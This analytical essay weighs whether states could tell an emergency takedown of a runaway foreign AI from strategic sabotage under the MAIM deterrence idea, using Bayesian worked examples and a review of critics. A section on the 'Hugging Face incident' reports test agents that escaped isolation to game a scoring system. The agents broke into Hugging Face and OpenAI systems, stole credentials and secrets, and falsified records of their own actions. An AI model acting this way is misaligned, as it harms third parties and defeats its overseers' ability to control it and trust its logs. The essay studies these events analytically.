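Checkable evidence does the most to distinguish a takedown from sabotage because saboteurs rarely have any. Suppose half of the states carrying out takedowns can supply it, against 5% of saboteurs. Its absence is then evidence of sabotage, with a likelihood ratio of takedown to sabotage of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. After a public claim and limited damage, failure to supply evidence would raise the probability of sabotage from 62.5% back up to 76%. An honest state that keeps its evidence secret to protect its spies will therefore look almost as guilty as it did before it said anything.

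Assuming independence makes the acting state's case look stronger than it is. A saboteur pretending to be a rescuer would plan the public claim and the limited damage together, so the target state should not count them as two separate pieces of evidence. If the limited damage added nothing to the claim, the probability of sabotage after checkable evidence would be 25% instead of 14%. Forgery is a larger problem, because if saboteurs became good enough at faking logs to reduce the last ratio from 10 to 3, the probability would be 36%.

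### Suspicion in Beijing before any attack

The target state's conclusion depends as much on its starting odds as on the evidence. If it started with even odds, a claim of emergency alone would lower the probability of sabotage to 45%, and limited damage would lower it to 29%. In a CNAS report of August 2026, Jacob Stokes recommended rehearsing how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. The reaction in China provides some evidence about the odds a real target state might start with.

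Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its commentary presented the CNAS report as the point where American efforts to contain Chinese technology turned into fantasies of force. It noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that Stokes's ideas could also enter official policy. It didn't mention loss of control, although the CNAS report does.

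The commentary suggests that Chinese readers would first suspect strategic sabotage if a Chinese data center went offline. It doesn't show that they would misjudge a real emergency takedown, because the exercise Stokes recommended does have a strategic purpose.

The news site Guancha (2026) was also hostile. Its headline called the proposal extremely reckless, a judgment it took from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who objected to attacking data centers over what China might do with them in the future. Guancha acknowledged that a think-tank report isn't a US government decision, but complained that such reports poison the atmosphere.

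Guancha, citing the South China Morning Post, also reports that Stokes said at an online event that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such an operation. That is a sensible precaution if the aim is to avoid acting on a guess. But it would make later evidence harder to believe, because an official in Beijing might think that anything Washington published after an attack had been chosen to fit a decision already made.

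State media write their commentaries for the public, and editors may want to warn Washington or rally readers at home, so the commentaries can differ from the government's private judgment. Official statements are closer to the government's position, though they are also public. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs almost six months before the CNAS report, Mao Ning accused the United States of attacking China's critical infrastructure and of "pre-positioning" there (hiding access in a network for later use). In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025), her colleague Guo Jiakun treated two cases disclosed by a Chinese industry association as the latest evidence of malicious American cyberattacks.

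Chinese researchers have also been reading American work on sabotage. In June 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) summarized a RAND paper by Philip Root, a former official at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. According to CISS (2026), cooperation would bring the greatest benefit in Root's game-theoretic model, but MAIM still dominates, and each side has reason to sabotage the other's AI through hardware and software. Someone who had read that summary could believe that an American attack was probably strategic without being told so by Global Times.

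The same center also publishes less suspicious work. Its June 2026 essay collection, *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States*, urges the two countries to work together, and one of its essays presents AI safety as an area of cooperation they should not neglect. The center and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since 2019. Longtime participants might be more willing to consider an American claim of emergency, but they may not be the ones deciding how to respond.

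China could also easily answer an American claim that a Chinese AI was out of control by pointing to American models. A TechRadar writer remarked that the United States is the only country whose companies have developed models that frequently escape testing and attack third parties. A Chinese official who shared that impression would find it odd for the warning to come from Washington.

None of this yields a figure of 80%, but it makes it plausible that the target state would initially think sabotage more likely than an emergency. An ally would face much less suspicion. If the target state started with 4:1 odds in favor of an emergency, the same public claim and limited damage would lower the probability of sabotage to 9%, without any evidence it could check.

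### Deciding whether to retaliate

Even a government that thinks sabotage unlikely may retaliate if it believes that leaving sabotage unanswered would be much worse than punishing a genuine emergency measure. Leaving sabotage unanswered could mean falling behind and inviting further attacks. Punishing a genuine emergency measure could start a needless conflict, and there is a risk that nobody would step in next time.

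If the target state does nothing, its expected loss is *p*L. If it retaliates, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)E. It should therefore retaliate when *p*L is greater than (1 − *p*)E, which is the same as

*p* > E / (E + L).

When the two mistakes are equally bad (L = E), the target state retaliates if it thinks the probability of sabotage is above 50%. In the worked example, it still puts that probability at 62.5% after considering the public claim and the limited damage, so it retaliates. Only checkable evidence, which lowers the probability to 14%, prevents retaliation.

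If leaving sabotage unanswered is nine times worse than retaliating against a genuine emergency takedown (L = 9E), the threshold for retaliating falls to a 10% probability of sabotage, and even the checkable evidence isn't enough to prevent retaliation. With E set to 1, the expected loss is about 1.29 from doing nothing and 0.86 from retaliating, so the target state retaliates even though it thinks the other side is probably telling the truth.

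The target state holds back only if the odds of an emergency are better than L to E. Starting from odds of 1:4, the combined likelihood ratio of all the evidence must exceed 4L/E. If L = 9E, that threshold is 36. The three signals together provide only 24, so one more independent signal with a ratio above 1.5 would be enough. But an official who believes that AI supremacy is decisive might put L at a hundred times E, which raises the threshold to 400. An honest state is unlikely to have evidence that strong, so the same belief that leads rivals to consider sabotage also makes an honest explanation unlikely to persuade.

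This picture may be too bleak. The model treats retaliation as all or nothing, but E depends on the response. Expelling a few diplomats by mistake does little harm, so a government might do it on fairly weak suspicion. Bombing the other side's data centers by mistake could start a war between nuclear powers, and a government that takes that risk seriously will set E very high as well. The target state can also wait, since the damage has already happened and a week spent checking logs could reduce *p* a great deal. It will be less willing to wait if it expects another attack or thinks the rival's lead is growing every day.

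### When both motives are present

An attack may be both a takedown and sabotage, a possibility the calculation so far leaves out. A state may have wanted to stop a rival's project for a year before it saw the rival lose control of its AI. Members of its government may also have different motives. The health minister could vote for the operation to protect hospitals, while the intelligence chief votes for it to delay the rival.

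This weakens even the best evidence, because checkable logs can prove that an emergency occurred but not that it motivated the attack. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, the target state expects 20% of such attacks to come from genuine rescuers, 60% from saboteurs acting without any emergency, and 20% from opportunists who wanted to wreck the project and waited for a real incident. Suppose also that opportunists behave just like rescuers, so the three signals' combined ratio of 24 favors both groups equally over ordinary saboteurs.

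The odds among rescuers, saboteurs and opportunists become 24:3:24. The target state is now 94% sure that the emergency was real, but the probability that the attack had a strategic motive is still 53%, just above the threshold for retaliating when L = E. The state might reasonably set a higher threshold for opportunists, since a rescuer would have stopped the same system and done some of the same damage.

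The target state is most likely to find a difference in damage that the emergency didn't require. In January 1939, Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. A target state could ask a similar question about a takedown. If stopping the pumps ended the break-ins, why did the hackers also delete the training data for the next model? The answer could be innocent, because rescuers in a hurry might not know which files were dangerous. And an opportunist who understood the test would leave the training data alone and settle for the delay that the takedown caused.

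### Open threats and covert attacks

MAIM makes the target state's problem harder in some ways. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be open about their readiness to attack, but they also value cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic fallout. Yet earlier in the same paper, they warn that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure raise the risk of escalation between great powers when the attacker is hard to identify.

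Up to a point, a state can be open about its readiness to sabotage AI projects and still keep its attacks secret. Everyone knows that states spy on each other, although individual operations stay secret, and sabotage could work the same way. Developers can't misread an attack they never notice. But if they find a strange fault and a few traces of an intruder, their government may mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, because it knows that its rivals are ready to sabotage AI projects and prefer methods that look like accidents.

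The target state will also have less reason to believe an honest state. Suppose that open preparations for sabotage shift the starting odds of emergency to sabotage from 1:4 to 1:9. After the same public claim, limited damage and checkable evidence, the probability of sabotage is 27%, about twice what it would be with starting odds of 1:4. States that openly prepare to sabotage each other's projects would need stronger evidence to show that a takedown was a genuine emergency.

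Even if every attack were announced, under MAIM the target state would still have to work out whether its rival feared an accident or feared being left behind. Better safeguards might satisfy a rival that feared an accident, but if they also made the project more successful, they would give a rival that feared being left behind more reason to attack again.

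## How an outside state would know that an emergency is real

A state that disables a foreign AI system and justifies this as an emergency response needs to have known beforehand that the emergency was real. The target state can at least question its own engineers, but the acting state has to judge from abroad, perhaps within hours, whether the system is doing harm and whether the people running it can still stop it.

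### What is visible from abroad

The largest AI data centers are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which describes a public database of these sites, analysts can estimate a site's capacity quite precisely by comparing satellite images of its cooling equipment with building permits and hardware specifications.

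Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit for detecting data centers by satellite at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. A data center of that size has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. That figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single test of an image classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than the classifier did.

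Sales records help account for the chips. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They can't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which should show up in a study of the power grid. But they note that some aircraft carriers have reactors of about that size, so a state might generate the power in secret. They also discuss spies, whistleblowers and intercepted communications. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy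 on most AI companies.

Satellites and power records are more useful to a saboteur looking for one huge training site than to a rescuer, who may have to find copies of a model running on a few machines in an ordinary office building.

Satellite images and intercepted messages don't directly show what a model can do or whether its operators still control it. A data center would look the same from orbit the day before and the day after its engineers lost control. Intercepted messages are more promising, since engineers who can't stop a system will probably write to each other about it, but they would show only what the engineers believe. Delaney says a government can follow a rival's work accurately and still misjudge where it is heading. He thinks influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and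 could be caught unprepared if they do.

### Missing a danger and imagining one

Jason Ross Arnold's critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers describes two errors a state could make in judging a rival's AI program. It could miss a real danger (a false negative). In Arnold's example, American spies overlook a powerful new model design in China, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. It could also see a danger that isn't there (a false positive), as when Washington notices China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence, and attacks.

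Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors:

- Chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model with much less infrastructure than American developers used for theirs, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior US officials.
- Progress may come in sudden jumps that leave intelligence agencies little time to react.
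- The work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States.
- Spying on a rival can provoke it, particularly because the access needed to monitor a project can also be used to steal from it.

He proposes setting clear thresholds for action and tracking more than the usual list. He would add advances in algorithms, model design and data efficiency, along with talent and energy.

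Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state monitors the 500 or so data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, and one of them has a real emergency in a given year. The state's warning system catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of normal sites. It will produce about five false alarms that year, so an alarm has a 16% chance of being real. If the state waits for a second, independent indicator with the same error rates, the chance rises to 95%. But the state will then miss almost 10% of real emergencies instead of 5%, so it reduces one of Arnold's errors by increasing the other.

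Independent indicators are also hard to find. A new cloud service would increase chip purchases, construction and power use, so a state that treated these as three separate warnings would be counting one development three times. Arnold's additional indicators are more varied, but they measure how advanced a project is. They would help a state decide whether to sabotage a rival, but would be of very little use in judging whether anyone had lost control.

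Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Either way, a state claiming an emergency would have the same weak evidence.

### Red lines that outsiders cannot monitor

A red line would remove some of the guesswork if outsiders could see a rival cross it. MAIM's main candidate for such a line is the start of an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis of MIRI, who tests MAIM against a checklist of conditions for successful deterrence, doubts that this line would work.

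One problem is that AI is taking over research gradually. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes steps so small that none seems to justify a response. Moving the red line earlier, to the development of models capable of recursion, would not solve the problem because it would also prohibit ordinary products. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended that.

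A model's abilities are also hard to predict. Abecassis writes that developers have been unable to say how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Models can improve considerably after training, as people refine them and connect them to tools. A foreign government would share the developers' uncertainty and have to work from secondhand information.

Abecassis also finds MAIM circular, because states would win inspections by threatening sabotage but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He thinks states could escape this problem only by threatening things not clearly linked to dangerous AI, which he compares to blackmail. This seems too strict, because governments often make threats on partial intelligence and might win inspections that way. But some of those threats would target harmless projects, which is the false positive Arnold describes.

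Abecassis would prefer a red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders could monitor much more easily. But crossing that line would show only that a state had built something large, not that there was an emergency.

How useful a recursion is as a red line also depends on how long it would take. Abecassis fears it would take days, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a recursion came too late to serve as a warning, inspections could support earlier red lines. Delaney points out that MAIM needs a recursion of moderate speed, because a very fast one would take the rival by surprise and a very slow one might never produce a decisive lead.

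### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, an exercise in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents looked for a way to cheat. They began to communicate through a server that supplied their software packages, and some eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

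Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures AI capabilities, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
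|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training leave each other messages on the server and use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server. OpenAI staff trace an alert to the test and advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| July 4–7 | The agents' heavy use crashes the server. OpenAI discovers the break-in, rebuilds the server and resumes testing. |
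| July 8–10 | Agents reach the internet again and find 14 Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left exposed. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19 | Agents break into more of OpenAI's internal systems, and an alert leads staff to begin stopping the tests. |
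| July 20 | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files and concludes that they were probably responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation. |

The incident is some evidence of how much research AI could do on its own by mid-2026. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and without human direction the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. This goes beyond assisting human researchers, but the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not design their successors, so it was not recursive self-improvement. The investigators also delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

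This supports Abecassis's point about gradual progress, though it doesn't settle whether a recursion would take weeks or years. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which would be useful in many products and in a recursion.

It also shows that months of warning may not help much. Nearly ten weeks passed between the first message on the server and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. A developer that started a recursion on purpose would know about it immediately, and a spy in its offices might too. But an emergency takedown depends on knowing that control has failed, which the developer itself may be slow to discover.

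### Judging within hours

A foreign government deciding on July 12 whether to intervene would have had to do so before Hugging Face had announced anything. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

Four days later, the government could have read Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had recognized that an autonomous system was behind the attack but didn't know which model it used. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions had been bypassed or an openly available model that had none. Both suggestions were wrong, since the main model involved was an unreleased one that its developer was testing. A government that relied on the announcement would probably have looked for a criminal gang or a hostile state.

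A government that traced the agents' traffic might have shut down a bystander's systems and left the agents running. The agents passed some of their traffic through another organization's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and sent instructions to Hugging Face's machines through a public dataset. Hugging Face's records did contain the name of OpenAI's server, but the two companies confirmed the link by comparing the stolen credentials that both had found. Hostile governments would find it much harder to make that comparison.

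The attack on Hugging Face was over by the time of the announcement, so a takedown that day could not have prevented it. But the danger continued, because on July 19 agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and by then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

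It is debatable whether this was a loss of control. OpenAI could stop the tests once it understood what was happening, but for more than a week it didn't know that they needed stopping. It finished shutting down the known workloads using that family of models on July 23, then found and shut down one more version on July 29. If the developer needed ten days to find everything on its own computers, a foreign state that bombed one building could not be confident that it had ended the emergency.

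The agents had also been researching how to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A state that obtained such logs would have to consider whether a human or the AI itself had edited them. Even with six days inside OpenAI and more than a thousand full transcripts, the investigators warn that their data is missing some of the activity.

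A real emergency might be easier to recognize than an intrusion at one company, because hospitals failing in several countries would attract more investigators and intelligence services can see traffic that companies can't. AI also speeds up investigations. Hugging Face used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, although the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. An explanation could therefore come sooner than the nine days it took in that case. But Hugging Face and OpenAI were willing to share what they knew, and rival governments might not be.

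A government should also expect accidents that don't require intervention. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. If a state treated every such incident as grounds for a takedown, it would soon attack companies that had already fixed the problem.

### Evidence that points to an emergency

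Some evidence would support a claim of emergency without also supporting sabotage. A simple test is whether the government making the claim could have assembled its whole case before the AI did anything wrong. If it could, as with a case built only on estimates of the rival's progress, the case doesn't distinguish an emergency from sabotage.

Activity outside the developer's network is evidence that an emergency is real. If three countries report that an AI has broken into their hospitals, they have no obvious reason to invent the same attack. Copies of the model running on machines its developer has never used would be stronger evidence, because a normal training project has no reason to put them there.

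An AI's attacks on outside systems don't prove that its operators have lost control, since their government may have ordered them. An AI that is also attacking its own operators is more likely to be out of control. OpenAI's agents stole secrets from OpenAI as well as from Hugging Face, which would be a strange thing for a developer to order. But this kind of evidence is usually inside the developer's network, where an outside state can't easily see it.

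The outside state could ask the operators to pause the system for ten minutes at an agreed time. If the break-ins stop, the operators probably still have control and can shut the system down themselves. If the break-ins continue, the operators may have lost control, copies may be running elsewhere, or the operators may only be pretending to cooperate. The test can't show which of these three explanations is right, but it's easy to run and could make an attack unnecessary.

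An appeal for help from the operators would be the best evidence. A developer whose project was going well would have no reason to ask a rival state to disable it. The operators could also say where the copies are running and what has already failed to stop them, which would help the rescuers limit the damage. The rescuers would still need to confirm the appeal by another route, preferably by talking to someone they know, because an AI with access to the staff's messaging accounts might be able to forge it. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform.

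An appeal may also come too late or not at all. A company might fear lawsuits or the loss of its secrets, and its government might forbid it to ask a rival for help. OpenAI could not have asked anyone to stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because the company didn't yet know its own agents were responsible.

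## Whether the threat of sabotage steadies or destabilizes a rivalry

Strategists call a rivalry stable when neither side believes it must attack or race ahead first to avoid a disaster. States that can't reliably recognize an AI emergency abroad will sometimes attack the wrong project, or attack the right one too early. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), these states would say openly that they are ready to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to make governments more careful, while their critics expect it to make governments more frightened.

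Critics usually begin by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think make mutual assured destruction hold, and doubt that MAIM has any of them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to most of these doubts.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Does MAIM have it? (Wildeford and Delaney) | Answer (Hendrycks and Khoja) |
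|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | No | The start of a recursion is one, and vague lines can also deter |
| Attacks that the other side can see coming | No, because a state may hide a project or misjudge its rival's | Any race has this problem, and inspections would help |
| Clear attribution | No | Anonymous sabotage still deters |
| Retaliation that survives a first strike | Unclear | MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation |
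| Retaliation that succeeds | Unclear, because developers may rebuild | Slowing a project and raising its costs is still useful |
| Weapons that are hard to lose control of | Unclear | Loss of control would alarm even a state's allies |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Not yet | Officials and norms will adapt |

The answers on retaliation and attribution are fair, but a threat to sabotage a project depends heavily on whether the sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined state might continue anyway.

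### If sabotage only delays a project

David Abecassis of MIRI judges MAIM by seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. A state can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. Its rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival could gain.
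7. The rival pays enough attention to costs and benefits for the threat to matter.

Apart from his doubts about monitoring, Abecassis thinks MAIM is weakest on ability and cost. A cyberweapon that destroys chips would have to reach different kinds of hardware run by different organizations, and technicians could cut the power as soon as they noticed the attack. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about a tenth of the centrifuges it could have. Missiles would have to hit enough sites to matter. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could move the training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground.

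If sabotage can only delay a project, a rival that pursues it risks only a delay and could gain dominance over the world. Abecassis concludes that the deterring state would therefore have to threaten something besides the project, such as its rival's other industries. That would be deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

He doesn't think every state would ignore the threat. Leaders are often cautious, and a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even if trying were worthwhile on average. But a government might be afraid to restrain its own AI companies because it could then lose the race.

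Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay has value. It does, but how much depends on what a state fears. If a project needs 24 months of work and sabotage destroys three months of work every six months, the project will take 48 months. A second country that is six months of work behind and suffers sabotage at the same rate will stay six months of work behind, but will need a year to make that up. Sabotage at equal rates therefore gives everyone more time without changing who is ahead. A state worried about accidents gains a lot from this if the developers use the time to make the AI safer instead of rushing to get back on schedule. A state worried about being left behind gains much less, unless it can attack more often than its rival.

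Repeated sabotage would also make a genuine emergency takedown very hard to believe, and the target country would probably treat it as another attack. Suppose a country's data centers suffer four acts of sabotage a year and one emergency takedown every ten years. The starting odds of emergency to sabotage would then be 1:40, and even with all the evidence in the worked example, the probability of sabotage would still be 62.5%.

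In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably also a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft would relieve the fear of being left behind but not the fear of an accident, since the original would keep running and there would be a second copy. A state that steals a model when it could have shut it down probably isn't worried about the model escaping.

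### What a state loses by backing down

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that giving up a project is about as bad for a state as losing it. This objection would apply even if sabotage were certain to succeed. But the two losses are not quite equal. A state that stops early keeps the money it hasn't spent, can use its chips for ordinary products, and avoids a confrontation. The rival's next move also matters. If both states stop, they stay roughly level, whereas a state whose data centers have been destroyed may face a rival whose own project is intact. Backing down is therefore much more attractive when the rival does the same.

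MAIM is meant to make restraint mutual, because each side can sabotage the other. But if sabotage only causes delays, a state that stops can't count on it to hold back a rival that continues. Rehman and colleagues' objection is then nearly right, since stopping alone could mean losing the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting a robust response would bid for dominance regardless of the consequences. The response they describe begins with mild interference. If the rival protects its project and refuses to talk, they say other states would be justified in considering "sober next steps", which would presumably be harsher than another cyberattack. This makes the threat more frightening, but it does so through escalation, which Abecassis said would be necessary.

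### Attacks that come too early

Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early because it misjudged how close its rival is to superintelligence. In RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of technological ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks intelligence on a rival's progress would be too poor to justify a war.

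Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for this danger, not MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' models. They present MAIM as a way to replace unstructured attacks with limited ones that the other side can understand.

A RAND study quoted in Import AI, the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect fast change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Leaders could believe all of this without having heard of MAIM. But the case for MAIM rests on the same beliefs, so an advocate who persuades a government of them may make an attack more likely. Import AI calls this a trap, because keeping leaders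 ignorant of what powerful AI might do is also unappealing.

MAIM also gives governments milder ways to attack. A covert cyberattack on a harmless project does far less damage than a missile, so each mistake is less serious, but a state will also need less certainty before it attacks. Suppose a state rates the harm to itself from failing to stop a dangerous project at 9, and from wrongly attacking a harmless one at 81 with missiles and 1 with a cyberattack. It should launch missiles only if it is more than 90% sure that the project is dangerous, but it should launch the cyberattack if it is more than 10% sure. The state will therefore attack many more harmless projects than it would if it had only missiles, and it may have underestimated the harm of doing so if the target state takes a cyberattack as seriously as a bomb.

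These mistakes would weaken the deterrent. Suppose an ordinary AI program is worth 1 to a state and a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 5. If rivals never attack ordinary programs, the bid is worth making only when the chance of being stopped is below 80%. If rivals mistakenly wreck 30% of ordinary programs, an ordinary program is worth only 0.7 on average, and the bid is worth making until the chance of being stopped reaches 86%. A state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has less reason to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor intelligence would be a problem without MAIM, but MAIM depends on good intelligence more than an ordinary rivalry does.

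### Who counts as the aggressor

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the state seeking total dominance, and that sabotaging its project can be a proportionate response. This would be a good argument if everybody agreed that a state was seeking total dominance.

However, whether a project is a "bid for dominance" depends partly on intention. A company may train a model to sell it, and its government may want the model for defense, yet the finished system might still give that country a decisive lead. A state considering sabotage would have to infer the project's purpose from chip purchases and intercepted messages, and the target would have to infer the purpose of an attack from effects such as stopped pumps. Each could sincerely conclude that the other was the aggressor.

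Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand the stakes. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

If governments came to accept sabotage as self-defense, saboteurs would have less reason to invent an emergency, so real emergencies might be slightly easier to recognize. If the share of saboteurs who claimed an emergency fell from 50%, as in the worked example, to 20%, the likelihood ratio of a public claim would rise from 1.2 to 3. But saboteurs would stop lying only if the target state also accepted sabotage, which a government that has just lost its most valuable project is unlikely to do.

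A state whose hospitals are under attack from a foreign AI can appeal to ordinary self-defense, whatever the AI's owners were trying to achieve, so an emergency takedown doesn't need new norms about dominance. If governments treated sabotage and takedowns as the same kind of self-defense, they would lose a distinction that could protect a state responding to a real emergency.

### When cyberattacks stop working

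*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to hacking, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain. This warning is harder to answer. A threat to bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country is much harder to believe than a threat to hack one, since states hack each other all the time. Mazarr writes that the basic threat behind MAIM "just isn't credible", and he doubts that either the United States or China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

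Even cyberattacks might be too dangerous for China to attempt. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and the policy would then deter them from sabotage.

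Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American threats to argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. They say nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to draw retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. The example supports the critics at least as much, because if vague threats protect American power plants from hackers, they may also protect the plants that supply data centers, which MAIM needs China to be willing to attack. Quietly spoiling a training run would do less damage than a blackout, so it might not provoke a severe response, but developers could also recover from it more easily than from most other attacks.

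Hendrycks and Khoja also treat hardening as a sign of belligerence in a state that refuses to negotiate, but developers have another reason to improve their security. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet and checking every login would help contain a misbehaving AI as well as keep out foreign hackers. A government that ordered this after an accident would make an emergency less likely, but its rivals might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Letting them inspect the security measures could reassure them, but it would also show them how to get past those measures.

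Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would protect its projects, conceal their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any maiming attack. They admit that this is risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would be worse for a rescuer, because concealment would remove most of the evidence that an emergency was real, and a state committed to retaliating would have limited its own choices before hearing the rescuer's explanation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI projects more resilient, but to discourage conflict.

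### Whether restraint can be an equilibrium

A set of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium under mutual assured destruction, but some critics argue that it is not one under MAIM. In their model, each state can develop AI at a moderate pace, race for superintelligence or attack the other's project. They argue that racing is always better than moderation, because sabotage only delays a racing state, while the payoff from success may be unlimited.

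Assuming an unlimited prize makes the argument look stronger than it is. If the prize is infinite, any chance of winning it has infinite expected value. But a state that develops AI at a moderate pace also has some chance of eventually reaching superintelligence, so its expected value is infinite too, and comparing expected values can't show which option is better. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finite payoffs and a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random, so the important question is whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

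With finite numbers it can be. The formula for the leading state's decision compared V, the prize, with D, the loss if the attempt fails, given a chance π that the project survives sabotage. If staying level with the rival counts as zero and D includes the investment, the state will hold back when

π < D / (V + D).

The rival must also be willing to carry out the sabotage. Let q be the chance that the project succeeds if nobody interferes, L what the rival loses if it does, and K what the sabotage costs the rival, including any retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if

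(q − π)L > K.

Suppose V and L are both 100 and q is 80%. D might be 5 if the racing state risks only its investment, and 50 if it also risks attacks on its ports and factories.

| What the racing state risks | Sabotage must succeed at least | Rival will carry it out if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Only the project (D = 5) | 95% of the time | 75 |
| The project and other assets (D = 50) | 67% of the time | 47 |

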